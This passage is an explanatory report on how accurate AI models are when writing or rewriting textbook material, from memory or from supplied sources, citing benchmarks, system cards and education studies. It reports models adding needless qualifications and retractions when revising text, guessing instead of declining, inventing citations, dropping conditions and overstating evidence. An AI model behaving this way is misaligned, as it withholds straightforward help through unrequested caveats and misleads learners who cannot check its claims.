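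OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5, a report on the model's safety and performance, describes such a test. The test used LongFact prompts for detailed answers about broad concepts or specific things, such as people and places, and FActScore prompts for biographies. Another OpenAI model, o3, listed the factual claims in each answer, then searched the web to check them in batches of ten and marked each claim as true, false or unsure.

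OpenAI reported the models' false claims both with web search and with browsing off. With browsing off, the models had to rely on their memory, as in free generation. The GPT-5 figures are for its reasoning version.

| Share of claims that were false | GPT-5, browsing off | GPT-5, browsing on | o3, browsing off | o3, browsing on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, broad concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 5.9% | 4.5% |
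| LongFact, specific things | 1.4% | 0.8% | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| FActScore, biographies | 3.7% | 1.0% | 24.2% | 5.7% |

The row on broad concepts most resembles a textbook chapter. GPT-5 made few errors there even without the web, and browsing removed about a third of them. On biographies, where its memory was weaker, browsing removed almost three quarters of the errors.

A newer model isn't always more accurate from memory. An excerpt from the journal *Nature* in Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do* reports that GPT-4o, an older model that does not reason before answering, got 1.1% of its claims about specific things wrong with browsing off, slightly fewer than GPT-5. This error rate doesn't account for how much a model writes or how hard the details are, so a model can lower it by making fewer, easier claims.

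A rate near 1% is hard to measure because the judge makes mistakes too. If o3 wrongly marked one true claim in a hundred as false, that alone would produce a rate of 1%. In a different test, on ordinary ChatGPT conversations, people agreed with OpenAI's automatic judge on 75% of claims. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the judge tended to find more real errors than the people did. Judges also differ in how they treat doubtful cases. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, the judge had to mark partly true, vague and unverifiable claims as true, so it counted only clear falsehoods and would give a good score to a textbook full of vague sentences.

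OpenAI's later reports point to further progress. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 on conversations in which users had reported an error. In August, an updated Sol replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT. Its error rate was roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on three sets of difficult prompts, including one of medical, legal and financial questions, according to *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026). The next month, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported substantially fewer errors again on conversations that users had flagged.

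These results aren't directly comparable with those in the table, because OpenAI chose prompts that models tend to get wrong and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. Other researchers have also moved to harder tests, such as *HalluHard* (2026), which examines conversations of several turns.

### From an error rate to a whole book

A 300-page textbook with 20 checkable claims on each page contains 6,000 claims. GPT-5's error rate on broad concepts is close to 1%, which would make about 60 of those claims false. Its error rate on biographies is close to 4%, which would make about 240 false.

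How many pages contain errors depends on how the errors are distributed. The simplest assumption is that they are independent, so an error in one claim doesn't change the chance of an error in the next. The chance that all 20 claims on a page are true is then 0.99²⁰, or 82%, at a 1% error rate and 0.96²⁰, or 44%, at a 4% rate. A 25-page chapter has 500 claims, so even at the 1% rate, fewer than one in a hundred such chapters would be free of errors.

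Real errors are not independent, because a wrong definition leads to wrong claims that depend on it. They are also unevenly spread, because models have more trouble recalling rare facts than popular ones. Suppose that 270 pages of the book cover standard material with an error rate of 0.5%, and the other 30 cover specialised topics with a rate of 5.5%. The expected total is still 60 false claims, but 33 of them are on those 30 pages. If errors within each part are independent, a standard page has a 90% chance of having no errors, and a specialised page has only a 32% chance.

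A student can't safely judge the book by its opening chapters. If she knows a little about averages and graphs, she will check those pages, find hardly anything wrong and trust the rest. But errors are more common in the specialised pages, which she is least able to check.

### What a 69% hallucination rate means

People often misread *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, one of the best-known measures of guessing. It is a benchmark of factual questions in fields such as law, health, science and software, made by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Its score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it ranges from −100 to 100. Declining to answer neither adds nor subtracts points. This is the scoring rule with k = 1, so a guess raises the expected score only if it has more than a 50% chance of being right.

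The company also publishes a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly, so a model that answers almost every question correctly can still have a high rate.

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the benchmark, 68%, and a net score of 46. The difference, 22%, is the share of questions it got wrong. Its hallucination rate is about 69% because the rate divides that 22% by the 32% of questions it did not answer correctly. Someone who sees only the hallucination rate could easily think that the model invents most of its answers. The same shares can be calculated from the published figures for Gemini 4 Carbon, which has the best net score.

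| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | 11% | 54 |

Claude gave more correct answers, while Gemini declined or only partly answered more than a third of the questions. Gemini's behaviour is probably safer for a beginner who can't tell right answers from wrong ones. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models had a net score above zero in the benchmark's early results, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, had 13. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the rise from 13 to 54 understates the progress.

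OpenAI defines "hallucination rate" differently from Artificial Analysis. For SimpleQA, OpenAI uses the share of all questions that a model got wrong, which gives gpt-5-thinking-mini a rate of 26%. Artificial Analysis's formula would give 26/78, or 33%, for the same answers, and 99% for o4-mini's. For LongFact, OpenAI uses the share of claims in a text that are false. Hallucination rates for two models are therefore comparable only if they use the same definition.

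According to OpenAI, the reasoning version of GPT-5 answered 40% of the SimpleQA questions wrongly without the web, yet only 1.1% of its claims about broad concepts were false. Much of the gap presumably arises because a model writing a chapter can include the details it remembers and leave out the others, while SimpleQA's questions are fixed regardless of what the model remembers. A student who demands particulars, such as the year of each discovery or the exact name of every software command, makes the task more like SimpleQA.

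### Errors that a claim count misses

When a model leaves a topic out of a chapter, the student usually sees no sign that anything is missing, as they would if a chatbot declined to answer a question. For example, if the model omits the condition that observations must be independent, every remaining sentence about the t-test can still be true. To find the gap, someone who knows the subject would have to compare the book with a syllabus or another textbook.

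The topics can also be in the wrong order. A chapter on the t-test may rely on degrees of freedom (here, the sample size minus one) three chapters before the book explains them. This leaves a beginner stuck, though an expert can follow the chapter because she already knows the term. Checking the claims one by one would not reveal the problem, because each sentence is correct.

A symbol can change meaning between chapters even when each formula is correct. Psychologists use α for the significance level, usually 0.05, and also for Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how well the items of a questionnaire agree, where 0.8 is considered good. If a model uses one meaning in chapter 6 and the other in chapter 9 without explaining the change, a student may conclude that a significance level of 0.8 is desirable. Checking each claim separately would miss this problem, but an automated audit of the whole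 book could look for symbols with two meanings.

Answer keys are hard to check by searching the web because nobody else has published answers to exercises the model has just invented, so someone has to solve them again. Counting false claims also treats a wrong answer in the key the same as a wrong birth year for Gosset, although the wrong answer may make a student abandon a method she had understood correctly.

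References are a known weakness of writing from memory. A model trained on thousands of citations can combine a real researcher, a plausible title and a real journal into an article that doesn't exist. Akari Asai, a researcher at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, tested GPT-5 for *Nature* on computer science questions that called for a literature review. According to the excerpt in Human Progress, GPT-5 without internet access invented or garbled 39% of its citations, about half as many as GPT-4o. With access, it scored 55% for correctness, which includes how well citations support the statements, compared with 54% for human experts. A student who looks up a reference from a textbook generated from memory may therefore find that it doesn't exist.

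Diagrams can be wrong in ways that the text is not, because a separate image generator often draws them. The lettering may be garbled, or an arrow may point to the wrong part. In August 2026, a school in Louisville, Kentucky, gave its students planners with a map that labeled their state "Venecky". *'Venecky' instead of Kentucky* (2026), a report by local broadcaster WDRB, also described a distorted periodic table and unreadable phases of the moon. Administrators had teachers tell students to tear out pages 19 to 36.

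Nobody has confirmed that AI produced the pages, though many people assumed it had. According to records in WDRB's *New records show Farnsley Middle School designed seemingly AI-generated agenda*, the school designed the planner and the district printed it for more than $3,000. The district said the pages were not part of its process for teaching materials, and it did not say how the school had made them. One boy noticed the mistake on the map on his first day because he already knew the name of his state, but a beginner in statistics might not notice that a graph of the t-distribution has the wrong area shaded.

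## Which method is more accurate when both are tested?

Comparing error rates from separate tests doesn't show which method is more accurate. A 1% rate of false claims in texts written from memory and a 25% rate of invented answers to trap questions come from two different tasks. A fair comparison would give the same model the same questions with and without the source text. The source would need to contain the answers, since otherwise the test would mainly measure how willing the model is to decline. Someone would then have to mark every answer for faithfulness to the source and factual accuracy. For the psychology student's chapter, this might take 200 questions on hypothesis testing and a few days of a statistician's time.

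The closest published tests meet only some of these conditions. In all of them, models answer questions instead of writing a whole textbook, and the scores measure those answers, not what learners understand or remember.

### Separate scores for grounding and memory

Google DeepMind (2025) ranked 15 models on the FACTS suite, which consists of four tests of factual accuracy. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes three of them, which test models with a supplied document, from memory and with a search engine. The fourth uses images.

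For the grounding part, people wrote requests about documents of up to 32,000 tokens from fields such as medicine, law and finance. The model must write a long answer, a summary or a rewritten version, using only the document. Two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, each fail a response if it contains any claim that the document does not support. They also fail responses that are too vague to be useful.

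The memory part has 2,104 short questions with answers in Wikipedia, such as who played the harmonica in the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. The researchers kept only questions that five open-weight models all got wrong. The search part has 1,884 questions, most of which take several steps. One asks for the month in which the European Medicines Agency gave a drug a certain status, and identifies the drug only by its database number. The researchers dropped any question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching.

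| Model | Grounding | Memory | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 30.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3% | 16.0% | 67.9% |

Scores can't be compared across columns, because each column has its own questions and marking. The table therefore doesn't show that Gemini 3 Pro is more accurate from memory than with a document, or that GPT-5 is the reverse. A grounded response passes only if all its claims are supported. If it has 20 claims, each with an independent 98% chance of being supported, it passes only 67% of the time, so a model can have a grounding score near 69% even if very few of its claims are wrong. A response in the memory part needs only one correct fact, but the researchers chose facts that are hard to recall.

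The judges also lower the grounding scores. Cheng and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with human ratings of 320 responses. Of the responses that people accepted as grounded, Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 17% and GPT-5 rejected 27%. If the judges are as strict in the real test, a model that satisfied human raters every time would score about 78%. Some of those rejections may have been correct, since people also overlook unsupported claims.

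Comparing models within a column is safer than comparing scores across columns. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on memory but 5 points lower on grounding, so a model that recalls more facts does not necessarily keep to a document better. GPT-5 mini trailed GPT-5 by 11 points on grounding and by 40 on memory. A learner who can only use a small, cheap model probably loses more accuracy by generating a book than by asking about a chapter.

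In March 2026, The Aggregate Digest newsletter listed GPT-5.2 first on grounding, with 76.17%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first on memory, with 78.93%, and on search, with 85.56%. The judges' strictness seems to limit grounding scores to 78%, and the top score is already close to that, so further differences between the top models may reflect the judges as much as the models.

### The same questions with and without web search

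*HalluHard*, from February 2026, does keep the model and the opening questions the same. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. Another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so the tested model gives three answers in each conversation. Outside programming, the tested model has to cite a source for each factual claim. An automatic judge then searches the web for the source, reads it in full where possible, and checks whether the reference exists and is correct and whether its content supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as hallucinated.

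In one example, a model correctly cited the paper that introduced the SimpleQA questions but said they covered time-sensitive knowledge. The paper stresses that the answers should not change over time. A student who checked only that the paper existed would have missed the error.

The researchers tested two models both with and without web search. The table gives their hallucination rates.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2, no search | GPT-5.2, search |
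|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

With search, Claude's average error rate fell by half. That average mixes two units, because the programming figures are the share of whole responses with at least one invented package, function or similar error, while the figures for the other three subjects are the share of individual claims that are wrong. On those three subjects, Claude's average fell from about 71% to 31%. But Claude did slightly worse with search on programming, and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with it on legal cases.

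A true statement with an invented reference counts as hallucinated, so these rates do not mean that most of what the models wrote was false. A model without web access must cite from memory. The reasoning version of GPT-5 had a rate of 87.3% on the research questions, although only about 1% of its claims about broad concepts were false on LongFact. Most of that gap must come from differences in the questions and the marking. Half of the research questions came from papers with only 5 to 30 citations.

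With search, Claude's rate of bad references on the research questions fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, and GPT-5.2's fell from 28.1% to 6.4%. Content failures fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2. According to the researchers, the models could not open PDFs from the links they found, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Claude relied more on encyclopedias, which may explain why Claude's claims matched their sources more often.

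A student who uploads her chapter avoids this problem because the tool already has the right document and can read it, so *HalluHard* may understate how much a supplied text helps. But its questions are also much harder to answer from memory than those in an introductory statistics course, which leaves more room for any source to help. The result shows that access to sources can greatly reduce unsupported claims on difficult subjects, but it does not establish that they would also halve for her chapter.

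The rates rose in later turns, except in programming. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first answer reappeared in later ones. This is evidence of the kind of spreading error that could affect a generated textbook, though it comes from three answers rather than twelve chapters.

To limit costs, the researchers used 100 opening questions for each subject except programming, and sampled up to five claims per answer. They compared the judge's verdicts with those of two postgraduates on claims from ten responses. The judge agreed with them on 97.0% of the references but only 87.9% of the content, so small differences in the table may not be real. Newer models did better. Without search, the reasoning version of GPT-5.2 had an average rate 11 points lower than GPT-5's. Models released since then have probably improved further.

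### With and without study notes

In a smaller experiment, *Evaluating Source-Based Large Language Models for Preclinical Dermatology Education* (Lin and Cho, 2026) tested NotebookLM, a tool that learners use themselves. Lin and Cho gave it 121 multiple-choice questions on skin disease, written to prepare students for a US medical licensing exam. In one condition, they also gave it 16 study guides written by medical students, 884 pages in total. In the other, they uploaded a blank page, because NotebookLM does not answer without a source. They asked each question three times and took the majority answer.

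NotebookLM answered 74.4% of the questions correctly with the notes and 66.9% with a blank page in their place, a difference of nine questions that was not statistically significant. ChatGPT-4o mini answered 84.3% correctly without notes. The experiment dates from December 2024, so the scores are out of date, but the pattern is still informative.

Giving NotebookLM a blank page was a poor way to test how well it answers from memory. It gave no definite answer in 38 of 363 attempts, perhaps because it was restricting its answers to the empty source. When Lin and Cho excluded the 22 questions with at least one missing answer, the score rose to 77.8%, which is higher than the score with notes. But this comparison is not fair either, because the excluded questions were probably harder for the model, and the score with notes covers all 121 questions.

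Whether the notes helped seemed to depend on how a question described the disease. On fairly easy questions, NotebookLM got 34 of 38 right with the notes and 27 with the blank page, a significant difference. On fairly hard ones, it got 15 of 26 right with the notes and 18 with the blank page, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cho suggest that easy questions contain the standard keywords that students also write in their notes, so the search finds the right passage. A harder question might describe blisters and crusts without naming the disease, then ask which bacterial toxin causes it. A similarity search may then return notes on the wrong disease.

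The notes also made the answers more consistent. Agreement between the three attempts was 0.93 with the notes and 0.68 without, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Lin and Cho attribute the consistency to the tool retrieving the same passages each time. If those passages are the wrong ones, asking again will probably produce the same mistake.

ChatGPT's higher score does not show that answering from memory is more accurate than answering from notes, because ChatGPT is a different model from the one that used the notes. Lin and Cho also did not check whether the guides contained the answer to each question. Faculty had not reviewed the guides, which covered the whole preclinical curriculum and may have contained errors. Models are also trained on a lot of text about exam-preparation topics, so notes of uneven quality may have added little.

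### With and without course materials

The most favourable result for grounding comes from a graduate course in statistics and linear algebra. In *Small Language Models for Curriculum-based Guidance*, Katharakis, Rossi and Mukkamala (2025) built assistants from eight small models with 7 to 17 billion parameters and gave them retrieval over 726 lecture slides and other readings. They report an average hallucination rate of 37.19% without the course materials and 0% with them.

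The hallucination rate of exactly zero calls for caution because the researchers graded the answers to 50 questions themselves and do not define what they counted as a hallucination. An answer without invented material can also fail to help a student. Even with the materials, Gemma 3 gave satisfactory answers to an average of only 10 of the 21 theory questions, and DeepSeek-R1 to an average of 2.9 of the 29 assignment questions. Some of these answers may have failed for reasons other than accuracy, because the assistants were supposed to guide students without solving the assignments.

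Lecture slides also can't contain the answer to every exercise. One assignment describes a factory where 5% of the widgets are defective. A test detects 95% of the defective ones but also flags 2% of the good ones, and the student has to find the chance that a flagged widget is really defective. The slides can supply Bayes' rule, but the model has to apply it:

(0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 0.71

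A source text helps less with calculations than with definitions, because the model can find the right rule in the text and still calculate the wrong answer.

*Pustak AI* (Sharma, Naik and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 739 exercises from Indian school textbooks in English and science for grades 6 to 8. The models answered with and without the chapter, which was supplied whole instead of as retrieved passages. Scores were higher with the chapter, but they measured how closely an answer's words and meaning matched a reference answer, not whether it was correct. A chapter helps a model use the textbook's wording, so it can raise the score even when the answer without it was equally correct.

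Without the chapters, Llama 4 Scout's answers matched the reference answers better in science than in English, with word-overlap scores of 0.47 and 0.32 out of 1. Many of the English exercises ask about a particular story, such as what a boy called Patrick thought his cat was playing with. A model that did not learn the story in training can only guess, whereas the science is covered in thousands of other texts. Answer lengths also differ between the two subjects, which affects the scores, but the result fits the idea that a source text helps most with material the model learned less well in training.

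Sharma and colleagues measured faithfulness as the share of words in an answer that also occur in the chapter. This is a poor guide to whether the psychology student could trust an answer. If her tool copied a sentence from her chapter but dropped the word "not", the answer would score a perfect 1, while a correct explanation in simpler words would score lower.

### When a source should help

A rough calculation helps make sense of these mixed results. Suppose one passage contains the answer to the student's question. Let s be the chance that the source is right, r the chance that the tool finds the passage, and f the chance that the model reads it faithfully. If these chances are independent, then

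P(right answer) ≈ s × r × f

With illustrative values of s = 0.99, r = 0.90 and f = 0.97, the result is 0.86. Suppose the same model, answering from memory, would be right 98% of the time about p-values and 50% of the time about an obscure statistics package. Using the source would then lower the accuracy of the answers she gets by 12 percentage points on p-values and raise it by 36 on the package.

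Retrieval is the weakest step in this example. Raising r to 0.99 lifts the result to 0.95, while a perfect source would add about 0.01 and perfect reading about 0.03. An r of 0.90 may be too high for a long textbook. Sourati and colleagues measured 78.9% for one search system in long documents, which would lower the result to 0.76. The student's earlier question about the t-test needs two passages. If the tool has an independent 90% chance of finding each, it finds both 81% of the time and the result is 0.78.

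Giving the model the whole document removes the need to search, so r is close to 1. But f may fall, since fabrication rates tend to rise with document length.

The formula counts every missed passage as a failed answer. In practice, a model without the passage can decline to answer, or answer from memory and may be right. The next table shows what would happen with 100 questions about the obscure package, using the original values of s, r and f. The last row assumes that the model declines on four fifths of the questions it would otherwise get wrong.

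| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the source, declines if the passage is missing | 86 | 4 | 10 |
| With the source, uses memory if the passage is missing | 91 | 9 | 0 |
| From memory, never declines | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| From memory, often declines when it would be wrong | 50 | 10 | 40 |

When the model with the source declines instead of guessing, the student loses five right answers and avoids five wrong ones. The number of right answers minus wrong ones is the same either way, because each guess has a 50% chance of being right. A beginner who can't recognize a wrong answer will probably prefer the tool that declines. The figures in the second row may also be too optimistic, because the passages the search returns can mislead the model.

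Models differ greatly in how often they decline to answer. In the memory part of FACTS, o4-mini got 20.4% of the questions right and GPT-5 mini got 16.0%, but o4-mini declined far less often and was wrong on about 69% of them, compared with about 16% for GPT-5 mini. The pattern on SimpleQA was similar.

Models seem especially likely to guess about obscure but real subjects. In a side experiment, *HalluHard* used 350 short questions about artworks and papers, some little-known and others made up. The models declined to answer more often when the work did not exist. *HalluHard* suggests that a little-known work may leave a few traces in the training data, enough to prompt a guess. Subjects without a good textbook may well be similarly obscure.

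The calculation also changes if "right" means what the lecturer will mark as correct. The source is then right by definition, so s is 1. An answer from memory can lose marks even when it is true, as with the two formulas for the sample variance.

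## Can a model rewrite an existing textbook without spoiling it?

The psychology student may want a chapter that matches her lecturer's exam but takes its examples from sleep research. She can give a model an existing chapter and ask it to change the reading level, examples or format while keeping the definitions, formulas and order of topics. She can then compare the new version with the original, which she can't do with a book the model writes from memory. In changing the wording, though, the model may also change the meaning.

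Most research on this scores the rewritten text. Two small experiments tested learners.

### How Learn Your Way rewrites a chapter

Google's experimental system Learn Your Way adapts a textbook PDF to the learner's chosen school grade and interest, such as music or food. According to *Towards an AI-Augmented Textbook* (LearnLM Team, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro first rewrites the text for that grade, then replaces only the passages that would suit an example from the learner's interest. In a physics text, it illustrates Newton's third law with a basketball example for one learner and an art example for another. The system highlights the replaced passages.

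For the reading level, the model aims at a Flesch–Kincaid grade, which estimates the US school grade a reader needs from the length of the sentences and words:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

The sentence "You may use this test only if the observations are independent" has 11 words and 18 syllables, which gives grade 8.0. If the model cuts everything after "test", the grade falls to −1.8, easier than first grade. The shortened sentence therefore gets a better score, even though it would mislead the student about the t-test. Google also wants the rewritten text to keep the original's facts and coverage, which a readability score doesn't measure.

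The system turns the rewritten text into narrated slides, a mind map and an audio lesson. In the audio lesson, one instance of Gemini plays the teacher and another, which has not seen the material, plays a student with typical misconceptions. Because these formats build on the rewritten text, a condition dropped in the rewriting would probably be missing from all of them. The system also adds short quizzes. The learner can open the original PDF at any time, according to Heldreth, Akrong and colleagues (2026), in *An experimental evaluation of an AI-powered interactive learning platform*.

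### What the accuracy ratings measured

Google's system rewrote ten OpenStax texts, on subjects from the Roman economy to sleep, each for three random combinations of level (seventh grade, tenth grade or undergraduate) and interest (basketball, music or food). Three education experts rated each component, such as the slides or the quizzes, giving 1 point for each criterion it met, 0.5 for each it partly met and 0 for each it did not meet.

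The rubric defined accuracy as "faithful to the source and accurate", so it's unclear how to score a version that repeats a mistake in the source. A component with "minor inaccuracies" or missing concepts still earned half a point. An average of 0.9 could therefore mean that a fifth of the ratings were half points for a small error or gap.

Elidan and Haramaty (2025), in *Learn Your Way*, report average scores of at least 0.85 on every criterion, while Heldreth and colleagues report at least 0.9 for every format and feature. Illustrations scored lowest, even though the team trained a model specially to make them after general image models sometimes returned inaccurate pictures when asked for simple educational ones. That is a drawback in statistics, where a beginner may rely on a graph of a distribution more than on the text beside it.

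### What the trial of 60 students can show

Heldreth and colleagues, from Google and a research contractor, randomly assigned 60 students aged 15 to 18 to study with Learn Your Way or an ordinary PDF reader. The students came from the Chicago area and had similar reading scores. All spent 20 to 40 minutes on the same textbook chapter, about adolescent brain development, and then took a 12-point test. Three days later they received a 6-point test by email, which 58 completed.

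The Learn Your Way group scored 9% higher than the PDF group on the first test. On the second, it averaged 78%, compared with 67% for the PDF group. Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.03). But the second test had only three questions, worth 6 points in total, so the difference of 11 percentage points was about two thirds of a point.

The PDF group had no quizzes, whereas everyone in the other group used them. Answering questions about a text generally helps people remember it, whoever wrote the text, so the quizzes may account for some or all of the gain. According to Google's report, the trial can't show which components helped. Heldreth and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment with a vocabulary app, in which personalised sentences and stories made learners more motivated but did not improve their learning.

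The type of quiz may matter too. *Balancing Efficacy and Engagement in Interactive Texts* (Bard, 2026) followed an introductory statistics course at Dartmouth College. In the part of the course where quizzes included written answers, each additional lesson a student completed was associated with about 1.4 more points out of 100 on the exam. In the part where lesson quizzes were multiple choice only, completing more of them made no apparent difference. Learn Your Way's quizzes were multiple choice, so they may explain less of its gain than expected. Bard's evidence is weak, though, because the two parts covered different topics and students chose how many quizzes to take. Students who passed a longer review quiz also did better on the exam, even though that quiz was multiple choice by default.

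No group in Google's trial studied a text generated from scratch, so the result also does not show that the source text helped. The teenage brain is a popular subject that is well covered in models' training data, so a chapter generated without the source, with the same quizzes, might have worked just as well.

An experiment at Tsinghua University came closer to isolating the effect of personalisation. Lim, Zhang-Li and colleagues (2025) built PAGE, a system that asks students about their degree subject and interests and searches the web for material that connects these with the lesson. The model DeepSeek-R1 then adds at most two examples, analogies or pieces of background to a passage. It is told not to change the core concepts. Forty university students used the same tutoring platform for 45 minutes, half with the personalised lessons and half with the originals. The personalised group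 scored higher on a test straight afterwards. However, each of the two courses had only ten students per group, and Lim and colleagues warn that novelty may have made the personalised lessons more engaging.

### Simpler sentences, missing conditions

The largest body of data comes from a simplification tool in the e-reader of VitalSource, a distributor of digital textbooks. Students highlight a difficult passage, and GPT-4o rewrites it. *Improving Textbook Accessibility through AI Simplification* (Johnson, Jerome and colleagues, 2025), written by VitalSource employees, covers 54,371 uses by 11,689 students. The company instructed the model to lower the reading level by about four grades, but it lowered the level by an average of 7.4 grades, from 16.7 to 9.3. It also made the passages a fifth shorter, although the instructions did not mention length.

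To check whether the meaning survived, the team measured the cosine similarity between each passage and its simplified version, and 94.5% of the pairs passed a threshold of 0.7. They chose the threshold by having OpenAI's o3 rate 40 pairs from each range of scores, then taking the bottom of the lowest range where o3 rated all 40 at least "mostly equivalent". The result is good evidence that the model rarely strayed from the topic, but much weaker evidence that it kept conditions and exceptions, because deleting "usually" or "only if" may hardly change the similarity score.

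In one of Johnson and colleagues' examples, a psychology textbook explains that an animal that has begun a fixed-action pattern, such as a squirrel burying a nut, "usually" continues even if the trigger disappears. GPT-4o's version left out "usually", along with a remark that the book was describing an idealised sequence of behaviour. Johnson and colleagues point out that the main idea survived, which may be what a struggling student needs most. They also found that when the model shortened long passages heavily, it sometimes dropped important qualifications.

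Another of the team's examples, presented as a helpful elaboration, would mislead the statistics student. The original passage says that studies with statistically significant findings are more likely to be published. GPT-4o explained such findings as "results that show a clear effect or change", a misconception that the textbook did not contain. In a large enough sample, a tiny effect can be statistically significant, while a large effect in a small sample may not be.

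Somewhat newer models also leave things out. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions about research papers they had been given. Their 75 long answers contained no inventions or distortions, but both models omitted material, and Gemini 2.5 Pro omitted the most of all the models tested. The test did not cover rewriting, but a student would find an omission hard to notice in either an answer or a rewritten text.

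VitalSource did not test whether the simplified passages helped students. Johnson and colleagues cite a randomized trial with more than 4,500 participants in which simplified texts improved comprehension, so losing some detail may be worth it for a reader who would otherwise give up.

### When an analogy breaks

A replacement example can be wrong, though replacing an example seems safer than rewriting a definition. Google illustrates Learn Your Way with an economics text adapted for a soccer fan. The new version uses the transfer market, where clubs buy and sell players, as an example of a market, and says that a player's income depends on how much clubs value his skills. But the buying club pays the transfer fee to the selling club, and the player negotiates his wages separately. A beginner could confuse the transfer fee with the player's income.

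PAGE's developers offer a piano analogy for neural networks, the kind of program that underlies language models. The sheet music is the data, and practising is the training. The analogy conveys that repetition strengthens connections, but a pianist practises a piece in order to play that piece, whereas developers train a network mainly to handle cases it has not seen. All analogies fail at some point, and a beginner doesn't know which parts to disregard.

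Learn Your Way at least highlights the passages it has personalised. PAGE instructs the model to remove any sign of personalisation, so a student can't tell which examples came from her lecturer.

Lim and colleagues had five education experts rank the original and rewritten texts without knowing which was which, then converted the rankings into scores, which are not percentages of correct statements. For accuracy, PAGE scored 77.8, the same model without web material 53.7, and the human-written original 55.5. No rewrite can be more faithful to the original than the original itself, so the experts must have rewarded something else, perhaps completeness, which was part of the accuracy criterion. Comparing the model's two versions is more useful. Without web material, the model tended to insert words from a student's profile without connecting them to the topic.

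### Broader conclusions than the source

A model can also turn a cautious finding into a general rule. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) examined 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of scientific abstracts and medical articles. They checked whether the summaries extended claims about specific people or quantities to a whole category, changed past tense to present, or turned findings into recommendations.

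One abstract reported that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients and left out the dose and the 26-week period.

Twenty of the 100 medical abstracts already contained a broad conclusion of this kind. The table shows how much that number rose when models summarised the abstracts, first with a simple request and then with an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

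| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | +69 | +73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | +45 | +60 |
| DeepSeek | +26 | +67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +11 | +4 |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse in every model in the table except Claude. Medical experts' summaries of 100 full articles were not significantly broader than the articles, and the odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

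These rates don't transfer directly to textbooks. Textbook authors normally write in the present tense about whole categories, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader conclusions were justified. The risk is greatest where a chapter describes a single study. A model could rewrite "The 25 students who slept less recalled fewer words" as "sleep loss impairs memory", and the student would no longer know how little evidence supported the claim. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) warn in a follow-up, *Generics in science communication*, that such unquantified statements can lead to overgeneralisation, especially when laypeople and scientists interpret them differently.

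The ten models are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the test directly with current ones. The closest study, *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite fault. It asked 12 models to revise paragraphs from computer science papers to hold up under peer review. GPT-6 Astra weakened or narrowed 38% of the authors' claims and retracted another 7.9%. Claude Opus 5.5 weakened or narrowed 12% and retracted 0.4%. When asked only to polish the paragraphs, none of the models added unsupported qualifications. Asking for scientific accuracy affected GPT-6 Astra almost as much as mentioning peer review.

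Some of this caution improved the text. Two PhD students checked 48 of GPT-6 Astra's changes, mostly apparent retractions, against the full papers. They agreed that 28 were warranted and 10 unnecessary. But they also agreed that 36 of 60 qualifications added by three models were redundant. If the psychology student asks GPT-6 Astra for a scientifically accurate version of her chapter, it may add more caveats than her lecturer expects, some of them warranted.

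Other requests can lead a model to overstate what a text says. In a small preliminary test, *Paper Pilot* (2026) gave two models cautious, made-up paragraphs and asked for versions that were "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal". The models overstated the evidence or added unsupported claims in all 45 cases. Strict rules reduced the rate to about 60%, and most of the remaining failures were dropped cautious wording. A student who asks for a livelier chapter is making much the same request.

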